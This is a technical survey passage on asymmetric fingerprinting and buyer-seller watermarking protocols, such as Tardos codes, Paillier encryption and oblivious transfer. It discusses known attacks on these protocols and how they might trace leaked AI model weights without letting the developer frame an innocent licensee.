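One tool for this is oblivious transfer. For each bit of the licensee's secret, the developer prepares two versions of a small part of the model, one for 0 and one for 1. The licensee receives the version that matches its bit. The developer does not learn which version the licensee received, and the licensee learns nothing about the other.

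If the copy leaks intact, the developer can read the 128 bits and show them to a judge. In one version of the scheme, the licensee has also signed a one-way image of its secret, a value that anyone can compute from the secret but nobody can feasibly reverse. The judge computes the image of the developer's bits and compares it with the signed value. A developer that had never seen the copy would have about a 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 chance of guessing the secret.

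The developer never has the finished copy, so an accused licensee cannot blame the developer or a breach of the developer's system. *Cryptanalysis of Two Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* (Goi, Phan and colleagues, 2004) lists this as a requirement for such protocols. The developer also cannot reassign the codeword to another licensee after a leak, because the other licensee never signed a commitment to it.

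The developer also needs protection from the licensee. In *On the (In)security of Two Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols*, Poh and Martin describe how a buyer who generates its own mark could choose one that is trivial to remove. To prevent this, the buyer has to give the seller a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the mark has the right form without revealing it.

### Why collusion makes this harder

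When three licensees mix their copies, the leaked file may contain only a third of any one licensee's secret. In a symmetric scheme, the developer could still compare the damaged word from the file with every codeword in its codebook. The developer has no such list in an asymmetric scheme, and there are far too many possible 128-bit secrets to search them all.

Pfitzmann and Waidner, and independently Biehl and Meyer, solved this by splitting each codeword. The developer chooses half of the symbols, and the licensee secretly chooses the other half and gives the developer only commitments to them. After a leak, the developer uses its own half to find a suspect. It then presents the symbols from the suspect's secret half that it read in the leaked copy, which it could not otherwise have known.

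A judge cannot open the commitments to check these symbols, so the accused licensee has to take part in the trial. According to Camenisch, the licensee loses unless it proves that most of its commitments contain something else. An innocent company that has lost its records may therefore be unable to clear itself. A trial may also force a licensee to reveal part of its secret, which makes later disputes about the same model harder to settle fairly.

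Pfitzmann and Waidner also designed a scheme in which the judge needs no help from the accused. An error-correcting code lets the developer recover one colluder's entire secret from the mixture, but this requires very long codewords. For 1,000 licensees, coalitions of three, a 128-bit secret and error limits of about 1 in 1,000, their formulas give a codeword of about 5 × 10^22 bits, some 50 billion times the number of weights in a trillion-parameter model. They regard their constructions as "constructive proofs of existence". Camenisch avoids the error-correcting code by adding a trusted third party, which has to act only if a case goes to court.

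Tardos codes are much shorter, but a licensee must not choose its own codeword. Two colluders could choose opposite symbols at every position, and under the marking assumption they could then produce any word. The symbols also have to follow the developer's secret bias at each position. The licensee therefore has to draw its symbols at random from a distribution it cannot see, and the developer must not see the result.

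### Drawing a codeword blind

Charpentier, Fontaine, Furon and Cox found a way to do this in *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes*. Their method, which they call "Pick a card, any card!", resembles a card trick.

Suppose the bias at one position is 0.1. The developer prepares 100 cards, ten marked 1 and ninety marked 0. It encrypts each card with a different key and publishes the encrypted cards in a directory that nobody can alter afterwards. The licensee then draws a card as follows:

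1. The developer shuffles the 100 keys, encrypts them all with a secret key of its own, and sends them to the licensee.
2. The licensee picks one, adds a second layer of encryption and sends it back.
3. The developer removes its own layer. It cannot see which key this is, because the licensee's layer is still in place.
4. The licensee removes its layer and uses the key to open one card in the directory.

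The protocol requires a commutative cipher, which allows the two layers of encryption to be removed in either order. The licensee gets a 1 with probability 10% but does not learn that probability, while the developer knows the probability but not which symbol the licensee got. The developer shuffles the keys separately for each licensee, so colluding licensees cannot use one another's draws to pick a favourable symbol.

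The procedure is a form of oblivious transfer with 100 choices instead of two, and the licensee repeats it for every position. Charpentier and colleagues estimate that about 100 cards per position are enough to resist coalitions of around ten.

### Fixing the biases before a leak

The unalterable directory also prevents the developer from rewriting its biases after a leak. Charpentier and colleagues show that this attack is hard to detect. The developer picks positions at random and replaces their biases with new ones drawn from the usual distribution, until the victim's score passes the threshold.

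If the colluders take each symbol in the leaked copy from a randomly chosen member of their group, an innocent licensee's codeword agrees with the leaked word at about three-quarters of positions. Most of these agreements involve common symbols and earn few points, but the new biases make many of those symbols look rare. With Tardos's settings for three colluders, each replaced bias adds about 1.08 points to the licensee's score on average. Replacing about 20% of the biases is enough to give an innocent licensee the score expected of a colluder.

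A judge who checks the replacement biases will find nothing wrong with their distribution. If the judge also asks for the codebook, the developer can invent codewords for the other licensees to fit the new biases. The judge could expose this only by examining another innocent licensee's copy. With the directory, the judge can instead open the original cards and count them.

### Disclosing half of the codeword

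If the developer knew none of the symbols, it would have to bring all 1,000 licensees before a judge after every leak. Charpentier and colleagues therefore let it learn roughly half of each codeword through a second blind draw, with the roles reversed. The licensee offers the keys it used in the first draw, one for each position, and the developer picks a fixed number of them. The developer chooses the same positions for every licensee, but the licensees do not learn which ones. A licensee cannot misreport a symbol, because its key has to fit the messages the developer recorded during the first draw.

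The developer then embeds the complete codeword without seeing the other half. The licensee sends each bit in encrypted form, using a cipher that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose a number in the file should be 50 if the bit X is 0 and 52 if X is 1. The developer computes the encryption of 50 + 2X without learning X, and the licensee decrypts the result.

A licensee could cheat by encrypting a different bit from the one it drew. Colluders would want to do this where all their symbols agree, because it would let them change positions that are fixed under the marking assumption. To discourage this, the developer asks the licensee to open some of the encrypted bits at positions the developer already knows. In Charpentier and colleagues' simulations, about 50 checks were enough to deter a coalition from cheating at all the positions where its members agreed. A licensee that lied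 at only ten of 1,228 positions would go undetected about two-thirds of the time, but ten false bits would usually change its score by only a few points.

A dishonest developer could also use the checks as a pretext to uncover the secret half. To prevent this, the developer must first show that it already knows the position by repeating a random string that the licensee attached to that position's key.

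### What the judge counts

After a leak, the developer scores the disclosed halves and sends a list of suspects to a judge. The judge checks the calculation, obtains the biases from the directory and asks each suspect for the keys that reveal its full codeword. Each party knows something different:

| | Developer | Licensee | Judge in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosed half of the codeword | Yes | Yes, but not which half it is | Yes |
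| Secret half of the codeword | No | Yes | Yes |
| Licensee's finished copy | Only if it leaks | Yes | Only if it leaks |

Charpentier and colleagues say the judge can discard the disclosed half and still reach a reliable decision. An innocent licensee should insist that the judge do so, because the developer has both versions of every marked part and can build a file containing all the symbols it knows from licensee 212's codeword. If the disclosed half has 614 positions, as in the earlier example with three colluders and 1,000 licensees, those symbols alone would give licensee 212 about 391 points. The threshold for the full codeword of 1,228 positions is about 184, so a judge who scored the whole codeword would almost certainly find the licensee guilty.

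Licensee 212's expected score on the secret half is zero whatever symbols the developer puts there, and the threshold is about 130. But the developer knows the biases and could fill the file with rare symbols, so the judge should also calculate the risk of a false accusation for the particular word in the file, as ZK-Trace does.

Each half has to be long enough to identify a colluder on its own, so the codeword is about twice as long as in a symmetric scheme. For a codeword of 1,228 positions with 100 cards per position, the developer has to send each licensee about 122,800 encrypted keys.

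The scheme requires an honest judge, although no trusted third party has to mark the copies. Even a licensee that the judge clears will have revealed its secret half, and should receive a new copy with a new codeword if anyone besides the judge may have seen that half.

### The cost of sending a copy

Asymmetric schemes can also require sending much more data than the file contains. *Communication Optimal Tardos-based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Kiayias, Leonardos and colleagues, 2015) measures this by the communication rate, the size of the file divided by the total data transmitted. If a developer used simple oblivious transfer for an entire file, it would have to send both versions of every part, so the rate could be no higher than 1/2. A 100-gigabyte file would then require at least 200 gigabytes of traffic.

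Kiayias and colleagues use a more efficient form of oblivious transfer, based on encryption that adds very little to the size of the data. Their scheme also uses Tardos codes. If the file is large enough, the developer can bring the scheme's rate as close to 1 as they want. At a rate of 0.99, the 100-gigabyte file would need about 101 gigabytes of traffic.

They also prove security against two problems that earlier work on asymmetric fingerprinting overlooked: accusations the developer has to withdraw, and participants who deliberately break off the protocol. In a scheme with half-disclosed codewords, a developer might have to withdraw an accusation if a licensee scored highly on the disclosed half but the judge found nothing against the licensee on the secret half.

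Another approach is to add the mark on the recipient's side. Bianchi, Piva and Shullani, in *Anticollusion solutions for asymmetric fingerprinting protocols based on client side embedding*, propose two ways to make this resistant to collusion. One gives each client a Tardos codeword through an existing asymmetric protocol.

### A stolen copy carries the same proof

The guarantee for innocent licensees applies only while they keep their copies secret. If a rival steals licensee 212's copy and publishes it, the secret half of the codeword will match, and the licensee's own records will confirm the match. Pfitzmann and Waidner acknowledge that a real trial would still have to consider whether someone had stolen the file from an honest buyer.

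Poh and Martin write that evidence of this kind gives the seller proof of the buyer's illegal activity, but a thief could have released the copy. Asymmetric fingerprinting may even leave a licensee whose copy was stolen worse off in court, because a judge may be too quick to blame the licensee once the protocol has ruled out the developer as the source of the leak.

The licensee must also protect its codeword, whose 1,228 symbols fit into 154 bytes. If an intruder stole the codeword and sold it to a dishonest employee of the developer, the employee could assemble the licensee's copy from the two versions of each part. The protection also fails if the developer, or a partner that runs the licensee's servers, can copy the finished file after delivery.

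## Buyer-seller watermarking protocols

Secure two-party computation lets a seller mark a file without seeing the result, but Choi, Sakurai and Park (2003), in *Does It Need Trusted Third Party?*, consider it too complex to be practical. In *A buyer-seller watermarking protocol*, Memon and Wong (2001) instead have an outside authority issue an encrypted mark, which the seller adds to the file without decrypting it. Researchers designed this protocol and its successors for images, music and films.

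### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, which the asymmetric Tardos scheme uses, allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In the Paillier cipher, multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives an encryption of their sum. *Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocol with Additive Homomorphism*, by Deng, Weng and Preneel, uses a generalised version of this cipher to mark images.

A toy version shows how it works. The buyer chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 5, keeps them secret and publishes their product, 15. To encrypt a number m between 0 and 14, anyone can pick a random number r that shares no factor with 15 and compute

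c = 16^m × r^15 mod 225

Here 225 is the square of 15, and "mod 225" means the remainder after dividing by 225.

Suppose the seller's file contains the number 10, and the mark should add 2 to it. With r = 2, the seller encrypts 10 as 218. The authority has encrypted 2 as 58, using r = 7. The seller multiplies 218 by 58 to get 12,644, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 225. 44 is an encryption of 12, because 16^10 × 16^2 = 16^12.

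The buyer decrypts 44 by raising it to the fourth power and dividing by 225, which leaves a remainder of 46. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 gives 3, and multiplying that by 4 gives 12. The exponent and the multiplier, both 4, come from the secret primes. The seller has added 2 to the file without learning what number was added.

The random number r is essential because it gives each number more than one possible encryption. With r = 2 instead of 7, the authority would have encrypted 2 as 158. If every number had only one encryption, the seller could encrypt all fifteen possible numbers and see which result matched the encrypted mark.

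Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes up 4,096 bits, so encrypting an image's 8-bit values one by one makes the image 512 times larger. *A Buyer–Seller Watermarking Protocol Based on Secure Embedding* (Katzenbeisser, Lemma and colleagues, 2008) proposes a different embedding method because of the heavy computation and data traffic.

### Memon and Wong's protocol

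Williams, Treharne and Ho, in *On the Importance of One-Time Key Pairs in Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols*, describe the messages in the protocol, and Choi and colleagues, who reuse its embedding method, give the arithmetic:

1. The buyer asks the authority for a mark and gives it a public key.
2. The authority draws a list of random numbers as the mark. It encrypts each number with the buyer's key, signs the encrypted list and sends it to the buyer.
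3. The buyer forwards the list to the seller, along with its certified public key and the name of the file it wants.
4. The seller checks the signature and adds a tracking mark of its own to the file. It then shuffles the encrypted list into a secret order, encrypts the file with the buyer's key and adds the shuffled list to it.
5. The seller sends the encrypted copy to the buyer, who decrypts it.

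The buyer can decrypt its own mark, so without the shuffle it could subtract the mark from the file. Suppose the file is 10, 7, 4 and the mark is 2, 0, 1. If the seller shuffles the mark into the order 1, 2, 0, the buyer receives 11, 9, 4, ignoring the tracking mark. With three numbers, the buyer could try all six orders, but a mark of several hundred numbers has far too many to try.

At the end, each party knows something different:

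| | Authority | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's mark | Yes | Only in encrypted form | Yes |
| Order of the shuffle | No | Yes | No |
| Original file | No | Yes | No |
| Finished copy | No | Only in encrypted form | Yes |

If the copy leaks, the seller reads its tracking mark and finds the record of the sale. The seller then gives an arbiter the leaked file, the signed encrypted mark and the order of the shuffle. The arbiter asks the buyer for the unencrypted mark and checks it by encrypting it with the buyer's public key. With a randomised cipher such as Paillier, the buyer must also reveal the random numbers used to encrypt it. The arbiter then shuffles the mark, looks for it in the leaked file, and finds the buyer guilty if it is there. According to Williams and colleagues, a buyer that refuses to take part also counts as guilty.

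### A mark moved to another file

The authority's signature covers the mark but not the file that the seller adds it to. Suppose a buyer purchases a cheap film and an expensive one, and its copy of the cheap film leaks. The seller can recover the buyer's mark by subtracting the original from the leaked copy. For example, if the leaked copy contains the values 11, 9, 4 and the original contains 10, 7, 4, the mark is 1, 2, 0. The seller can then add this mark to the expensive film, which never leaked. The signature is genuine, so the arbiter would find the buyer guilty of leaking both films.

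Lei and colleagues identified this unbinding problem and changed the protocol to prevent it. The buyer signs an agreement that names the film. For each sale, the authority creates a new mark and signs the encrypted mark and the agreement together. If the seller moves the mark to another film, the agreement will not name that film. Williams and colleagues warn that the authority must not see the original film, because anyone who has both the film and the mark can fabricate evidence.

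The signature does not protect a buyer who uses the same key twice. Suppose the buyer purchases the expensive film first. When it then buys the cheap film, the seller skips the authority and reuses the encrypted mark from the first sale. If the cheap film leaks, the seller can extract this mark and add it to the expensive film. The signed agreement from the first sale then matches the fabricated copy.

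Lei and colleagues therefore have the buyer create a new pair of keys for every purchase. An old encrypted mark is useless with a new key, because the buyer could not decrypt the resulting file. A protocol that Hu and Zhang published in 2009 skipped this step to save time, letting buyers collect many marks in advance under one key. Williams and colleagues showed that this allowed a seller to reuse an old mark, even though the buyer signs a message tying each mark to a file.

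New keys protect buyers, but Williams and colleagues point out that a buyer who plans to leak a file benefits from reusing an old one, because the buyer can plausibly deny the leak if the seller could have fabricated the evidence. They conclude that the seller should reject repeated keys, and may later have to prove to the arbiter that it did so.

### Conspiracy between the seller and the authority

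In Memon and Wong's protocol, the authority knows the buyer's mark and the seller has everything else needed to recreate the buyer's copy. Choi and colleagues note that the buyer is safe only if the authority is honest and keeps no record of the marks. The buyer cannot check whether the authority keeps such a record.

In an anonymous version by Ju and Kim, the judge could also collude with the seller. Each buyer encrypts its private key so that the judge can recover it and settle a dispute without the buyer's help. But if the seller sends the judge the copy encrypted for that buyer, the judge can use the key to decrypt it.

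Choi and colleagues tried to stop the authority from learning which mark a buyer uses. In their protocol, the authority offers several marks, each under an extra layer of encryption, and the buyer picks one through a blind draw like the card trick described earlier. If it offers 100 marks, the authority should have only a 1 in 100 chance of guessing which one the buyer picked.

Goi and colleagues broke this protocol a year later. They found that part of each encrypted mark stays the same when the buyer adds its own layer of encryption, so the authority can recognise which mark the buyer picked. The authority can do this only if it used a different random number for each mark. Choi and colleagues had the authority use the same number for every mark, which hides the buyer's choice but lets the buyer work out all the other marks offered.

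A better cipher would not fix the protocol, because the buyer must later send the seller the chosen mark in encrypted form. The seller can show this encrypted mark to the authority, which created it and can look up the number behind it. In *Cryptanalysis of a generalized anonymous buyer-seller watermarking protocol of IWDW 2004*, Goi, Phan and Siddiqi (2005) also broke a follow-up protocol by Choi and Park, again showing that an attacker could discover the buyer's mark.

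Goi and colleagues' own design lets the buyer create the mark, so nobody else knows it. This removes the accomplice but brings back the danger that a buyer will choose a mark it can easily remove. According to Deng and colleagues, the design also has the unbinding problem.

### Settling a dispute without the buyer

If an arbiter needs the buyer's mark or private key, losing those records endangers an innocent buyer as much as it does with the split codewords described earlier. In *Secure buyer*, Zhang, Kou and Fan (2006) remove the third party and build the mark from two secrets. Deng and colleagues object that the accused buyer would still have to reveal its key or its part of the mark, which they consider unrealistic.

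In one protocol, the buyer creates a new key pair for each sale and deposits an encrypted copy of the private key, which only a certification authority can decrypt. The buyer also proves to the seller that this copy contains the right key. If there is a dispute, the buyer does not have to do anything. The authority recovers the private key and sends it to the judge, who decrypts the buyer's part of the watermark and compares the complete watermark with the leaked file.

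However, this again gives the seller a possible accomplice. The seller can keep the encrypted copy it sent to the buyer, and the authority can recover the key that opens it, so together they could decrypt the buyer's exact copy. Deng and colleagues assume that the authority is trustworthy. Dividing the deposited key among several organisations would make a conspiracy harder, since the seller would have to corrupt all of them.

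The arbiter can also be dishonest. *Watermarking protocol of secure verification* describes how an arbiter who learns enough to check a mark could remove it from the leaked file and resell unmarked copies. Si, Lin and Chen (2026), in *TIM*, address a similar danger in verifying who owns an image. The owner gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof instead of the secret values that determine the mark and its position. The verifier would need those values to forge or remove the mark.

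### Repairs that failed

In 2007 Ibrahim and colleagues published two protocols that they said solved the unbinding, conspiracy and dispute-participation problems together. Poh and Martin found three attacks that work on both.

In the simplest attack, the buyer, who creates its own mark, chooses a weak one, which nothing prevents. In another, the certification authority, which decrypts the mark to check it, could pass it to the seller. Ibrahim and colleagues had removed the watermark authority to prevent conspiracy, but they gave the certification authority the same knowledge.

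In the third attack, the buyer prepares three different marks. The buyer sends the seller the first mark in a sealed message, which the seller will forward to the certification authority for checking and keep for use in any dispute. The buyer also sends the second mark, encrypted for embedding, and a signature that ties the third to the purchase. The buyer then intercepts the forwarded message and replaces it with one containing the second mark, so the check succeeds and the seller embeds that mark in the file. If the file leaks, the arbiter opens the seller's stored message, searches the file for the first mark, doesn't find it and clears the buyer.

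This attack harms an honest seller, unlike a conspiracy with the certification authority, which harms an honest buyer. Poh and Martin trace the interception to the step that Ibrahim and colleagues added to spare buyers from taking part in disputes. An ordinary secure connection between the seller and the authority would have prevented it. Williams and colleagues later added a fourth attack, showing that in the protocol they examined, the seller could also reuse a mark from an earlier sale.

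Designers had mostly argued that their protocols resisted known attacks. In *A Provably Secure Anonymous Buyer–Seller Watermarking Protocol* (2010), Rial, Deng and colleagues observe that existing protocols had no formal security analysis. They define a protocol as secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that would be impossible in an imaginary system where a perfectly honest party handles every sale and dispute. They prove that an anonymous protocol meets this definition, build it, and measure its efficiency.

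A security proof is stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But it depends on its assumptions, so a proof that assumes an authority is honest gives the buyer no protection against that authority.

### Whom the buyer has to trust

Designs without a watermark authority can still leave someone able to help the seller frame a buyer:

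| Protocol | Who creates the buyer's mark | Who could help the seller recreate the copy | Does the accused buyer have to take part in a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memon and Wong | The authority | The authority | Yes |
| Ju and Kim | The authority | The authority or the judge | No |
| Choi and colleagues | The authority, which offers several | The authority | Yes |
| Lei and colleagues | The authority | The authority | No, the authority can recover the mark |
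| Goi and colleagues | The buyer | Nobody, if the buyer keeps its secrets | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The buyer | The certification authority | No |
| Deng and colleagues | The buyer and seller together | The certification authority | No |

In each of these protocols, if a judge can decide the case without the buyer, someone other than the buyer can recover its mark or key. An innocent licensee that fears a dishonest developer should prefer to keep the only copy of its secret, if it can store it safely for years. A licensee more worried about losing its records might accept a deposited key. Even in the design by Goi and colleagues, the buyer must trust the certification authority to attach the right keys to its name.

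Protocols with only two parties leave no third party to collude with the seller, but they are also difficult to secure. *Lime* describes a weakness in schemes based on oblivious transfer. A dishonest seller could put the same mark in both versions it offers, while making them look different, and would then know which mark the buyer received. *Lime* therefore requires the seller to also send a signed message stating the mark's content, so that the buyer can notice the deception.

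In *Confidential Smart Contracts and Blockchain to Implement a Watermarking Protocol*, Frattolillo (2025) replaces the authority with a program that runs inside a sealed area of a processor. The program creates a random string as the buyer's part of the mark and gives it to the seller encrypted. It also publishes a hash of the sale record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. After a leak, the seller extracts the string and recomputes the hash. A match with the published hash identifies the buyer, who does not have to reveal anything.

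The hash covers a description of the file, so the seller cannot move the string to a different file. The hash also requires an exact reading, since one wrong bit would change the whole result, so Frattolillo includes an error-correcting code.

In Frattolillo's protocol, the sealed program has access to both the random string and the key that decrypts the buyer's copy, so the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the service that certifies the program and the servers that manage its keys. Frattolillo nevertheless describes the protocol as free of trusted third parties. Frattolillo acknowledges published attacks on such processors, but the security analysis assumes that the processor running the program cannot be corrupted. Running the program on several processors and comparing the results would expose one that calculated wrongly, but not one that leaked the key.

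Some recent schemes give the recipient less protection. *Attestream (2026)*, a system for distributing machine-learning data, attributes a leak only if the file matches a fingerprint whose hash the recipient has also signed. Like a dated commitment, the signature prevents later changes to the record, but a provider that kept the marked file could still release it. *TableMark (2026)*, a symmetric scheme for marking synthetic data tables, identifies a buyer by comparing the leaked table with a database of all buyers' marks.

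## Applying these protocols to model weights

A seller can slightly change almost any combination of an image's pixels without a viewer noticing. A neural network is harder to mark under encryption because it may have billions of weights, changes to some weights can disrupt the effect of others, and the finished model's answers to queries may reveal the mark.

The Paillier cipher works with whole numbers, so the developer first has to convert the weights, for example by multiplying each one by a million and rounding, which turns 0.0137 into 13,700. The licensee would divide by a million after decryption. The mark also has to survive the format in which the licensee stores the model. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values near 0.0137 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding would usually erase a change of 0.00001.

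### The size of an encrypted model

With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes up 512 bytes. A model with 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 51 terabytes if the developer encrypts the weights one by one. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, delivery would take nearly five days instead of half an hour. The developer would also have to repeat the work for every licensee, because each has its own key.

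The times in this table assume that one encryption takes 10 milliseconds on one processor core:

| What the developer encrypts | Encrypted numbers | Data to send | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight separately | 100 billion | 51 terabytes | 32 years |
| Every weight, packed 60 to a number | 1.7 billion | 0.85 terabytes | 6 months |
| 10,000 marked weights and 990,000 others | 1 million | 512 megabytes | 3 hours |
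| 10,000 marked weights | 10,000 | 5 megabytes | 100 seconds |

Packing fits about 60 weights side by side into one encrypted number, with some space between them. The developer can still add a mark to all 60 at once. But in Memon and Wong's protocol the seller also shuffles the encrypted mark, and Paillier encryption has no way to rearrange weights within one encrypted number.

### Encrypting only the marked weights

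The option in the last row of the table reveals where the mark is, although its overhead looks manageable. The licensee receives 10,000 encrypted weights and all the others unencrypted, so it knows which ones to attack. The encrypted weights are only one in 10 million of the model's weights, and adding noise to all of them might barely affect the model. A single licensee could therefore erase its mark without comparing copies with anyone. Colluders could also change positions where their codewords agree, which breaks the marking assumption. These attacks mainly help leakers escape rather than frame anyone.

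The developer can hide the marked weights among others, as in the third row. A licensee that wanted to damage 90% of the marked weights would then have to alter about 900,000 weights. Even that is fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's weights, so the model might still work.

Researchers who train models under encryption also save work by encrypting only part of the model. *Encrypt What Matters* finds that encrypting only the last layer is often enough to hinder attacks that use the model's weights to learn about the training data. Revealing which layer is encrypted does no harm in that setting, whereas the location of a mark is sensitive.

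The developer could instead put the mark in weights that the model cannot do without. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *FedZKP* with an ownership mark for federated learning. They put the mark in the network's scale factors, which are few and affect every signal that passes through. Their attacker knew the mark and its location, and added random noise to the scale factors. Enough noise to push a 2,048-bit mark below the detection limit also reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 image classifier from 94.1% to 78.6%.

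Karim and colleagues also tested a more targeted attack than random noise, in which recipients knew their own codewords and retrained their copies to reverse the mark, which was also in the scale factors. After 300 short training episodes, 15 of 20 copies still scored above the accusation threshold. After 600 episodes none did, and after 1,200 all 20 scored so low that the tracer could detect tampering. The trace never identified an innocent recipient as the source of the leak.

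This result matters for asymmetric fingerprinting because the licensee knows its own codeword by design. In ZK-Trace, the directions for reading the mark are also public. A developer that uses an asymmetric protocol should keep its reading directions secret, but commit to them first so that it cannot change them later.

### Marks that can be added and marks that need training

With Paillier encryption, the developer can add encrypted numbers and multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows. It can therefore embed any mark that amounts to adding fixed changes to the weights.

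PPMoE's mark is of this kind, because Liu and colleagues make each copy by adding ready-made packages of weight changes to the base weights. Suppose the licensee sends the developer 64 encrypted selectors, one for each package. The selector is 1 for the sixteen packages in its codeword and 0 for the rest. For each affected weight w, the developer computes an encryption of

w + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s₆₄d₆₄

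Each s is a selector, and each d is the change that the corresponding package makes to that weight. The licensee decrypts the result to get a working copy, and the developer doesn't learn which packages it added.

Under this protocol, a licensee that sent 64 zeros would receive the unmarked base model. To prevent this, each licensee would have to prove, without revealing its codeword, that it had selected exactly one package at each position. The packages also change many weights, because Liu and colleagues merge them into the attention modules of every layer up to the highest marked one. If they changed 100 million weights, the encrypted copies of those weights would take up 51 gigabytes.

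In ZK-Trace, the server instead retrains each copy, balancing the mark against the model's accuracy. If the codeword is encrypted, the first training step produces encrypted weights, and later steps have to multiply these by one another, which Paillier encryption cannot do. Fully homomorphic encryption can, but *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) notes that its heavy computation limits its practical use.

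A developer can sometimes avoid the training. Each bit of ZK-Trace's weight mark is the sign of a weighted sum of 4,800 scale factors. For each bit of a 614-bit codeword, the developer can calculate a pattern of changes that sets that bit without disturbing the others, then add the patterns under encryption. The licensee would send about 0.3 megabytes of encrypted bits and receive about 2.5 megabytes of encrypted scale factors. Karim and colleagues' copies became less accurate even with training to limit the damage, so a mark added without training could well reduce accuracy more.

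### Checking a copy that the developer cannot see

A developer normally tests a model before delivering it. In an asymmetric protocol, the developer has no finished copy to test, and an untried combination of changes might make the model worse. The developer can instead build and test sample copies with random codewords. If 300 samples all work, it can be fairly confident that at most about 1% of codewords produce a faulty copy.

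The licensee can test its own copy after delivery, but it could falsely report a fault, receive a replacement with a different codeword, and mix the two copies to weaken the mark. The developer could ask for proof of the fault. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on zero-knowledge proofs of a neural network's performance, which might let a licensee prove its test results without showing its weights. Such a proof has to cover the model's calculations on every test question, so it would take a lot of computation for a large language model.

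The developer can also learn a secret mark by querying the model. Suppose licensee 212 receives its PPMoE copy through a perfectly secure protocol and uses it to run a public chatbot. The developer knows the triggers, so it can send them to the chatbot and work out the codeword from the answers, as Liu and colleagues did for nearly all their test copies. It can then assemble the licensee's copy and leak it. A film seller can't learn a buyer's mark this way, because it can't query the buyer's copy remotely.

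The same danger applies to any mark that the developer can read through queries. *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2025) describes marks of this kind for participants in federated learning. Protecting licensees against framing requires putting the licensee's secret in a part of the mark that shows only in the weights. The developer could still use a separate mark, readable through queries, to find a suspect.

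### What researchers have built for neural networks

Research on protecting models usually treats the customer as the potential attacker. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) classifies 36 approaches and considers attackers who either redistribute a legally obtained copy or reconstruct the model by querying a paid service. It does not include a dishonest model owner among its threats.

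Two papers with relevant-sounding titles address different problems. *Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-seller Environment* (2023) describes a model that works properly only with a key, which protects the seller against unauthorised use but does not protect a buyer whom the seller accuses of a leak. In *Gimme That Model!*, Amorós, Hafiz and colleagues (2020) proposed a protocol for trading models, which is a different task from blind marking.

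Work on federated learning comes closer to the problem. Participants sometimes encrypt their updates so that the server cannot infer anything about their data, which means the server has to mark a model it cannot read. *A White-Box Watermarking Modulation for Encrypted DNN in Homomorphic Federated Learning* (2024) presents the first method for marking the weights of an encrypted network. Ordinary marking methods fail on encrypted weights because they use functions such as "take the larger of x and zero", whereas homomorphic encryption supports only addition and multiplication. The new method performed as well as marking without encryption.

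*FedCrypt* (2024) goes further by having its server train the mark into the encrypted model's internal responses to a set of trigger inputs. In experiments, its accuracy and resistance to several attacks matched those of unencrypted models. *FedHoeffCrypt* (2026) applies server-side marking to encrypted models that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices.

These experiments show that a server can mark a network without seeing it, even when embedding the mark requires training. However, *FedCrypt* is designed to prove ownership, which the server and participants can do jointly. An asymmetric trace would need a different mark in each recipient's copy, and the server would have to embed each mark without knowing what it is.

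In *RobWE* (2024), each participant creates its own private mark and embeds it in its own part of the model. The server doesn't have to know this mark, as a licensee afraid of framing would want. But *RobWE* is also meant for proving ownership, where participants want their marks present. A licensee planning a leak would leave its mark out or keep an unmarked copy.

Li and colleagues require that participants in federated learning can prove ownership independently and cannot impersonate one another. They also require a way to trace traitors, but their scheme does this with a key that only the server knows. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) set out protocols for three situations and concluded from its experiments that the marks then available could not meet all the requirements.

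### Credentials that only the recipient holds

In FedZKP, each participant chooses a secret string of bits, which the server never sees, and a large table of random bits. The participant multiplies the two, flips a fixed number of bits in the result, and publishes the table and the altered result. Anyone could recover the secret by ordinary algebra if no bits were flipped, but researchers believe that the flips make recovering it infeasible.

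The server combines and hashes all the participants' public values, and this hash becomes the mark in the shared model. Before training begins, each participant checks that its own values went into the hash, so the server cannot leave a participant out unnoticed.

To claim the model later, a participant shows that the hash matches the mark closely enough, then proves that it knows the secret behind one of the public values. In each round of the proof, the participant seals three messages and the verifier chooses two to open. Someone without the secret has a 2/3 chance of passing one round, but about a 1 in 7 × 10^52 chance of passing 300. In one setting, Yang and colleagues needed 2.2 seconds to generate such a proof and 17.9 seconds to check it. In their tests on two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, with up to 50 participants, the mark reduced accuracy by no more than 2%.

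FedZKP cannot trace a leak to one participant, because all the participants have the same mark. If one of ten leaks the model, all ten can give a valid proof. Yang and colleagues also assume that the participants are honest. This is reasonable when the participants are defending a model they own together, but not when one of them is suspected of leaking it.

ZK-Trace adds a secret codeword for each recipient to this system and ties each proof to a hash of the complete model file, so nobody can reuse the proof for a different file. But the codeword comes from the server and is unrelated to the recipient's private key, so the key cannot show who released a leaked copy. For that, the copy would have to contain a secret that only the recipient knew, which brings back the problem of embedding a secret that the server cannot see.

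### Receipts and protected hardware

A signed delivery receipt is much simpler, and it can settle which copy a licensee received. Karim and colleagues warn that a random number supplied by the recipient would not by itself prove delivery. In an asymmetric protocol, the developer has no finished file to hash, but both parties can sign a hash of the encrypted package. If the licensee keeps the package and its key, a judge can later decrypt the package and read the mark.

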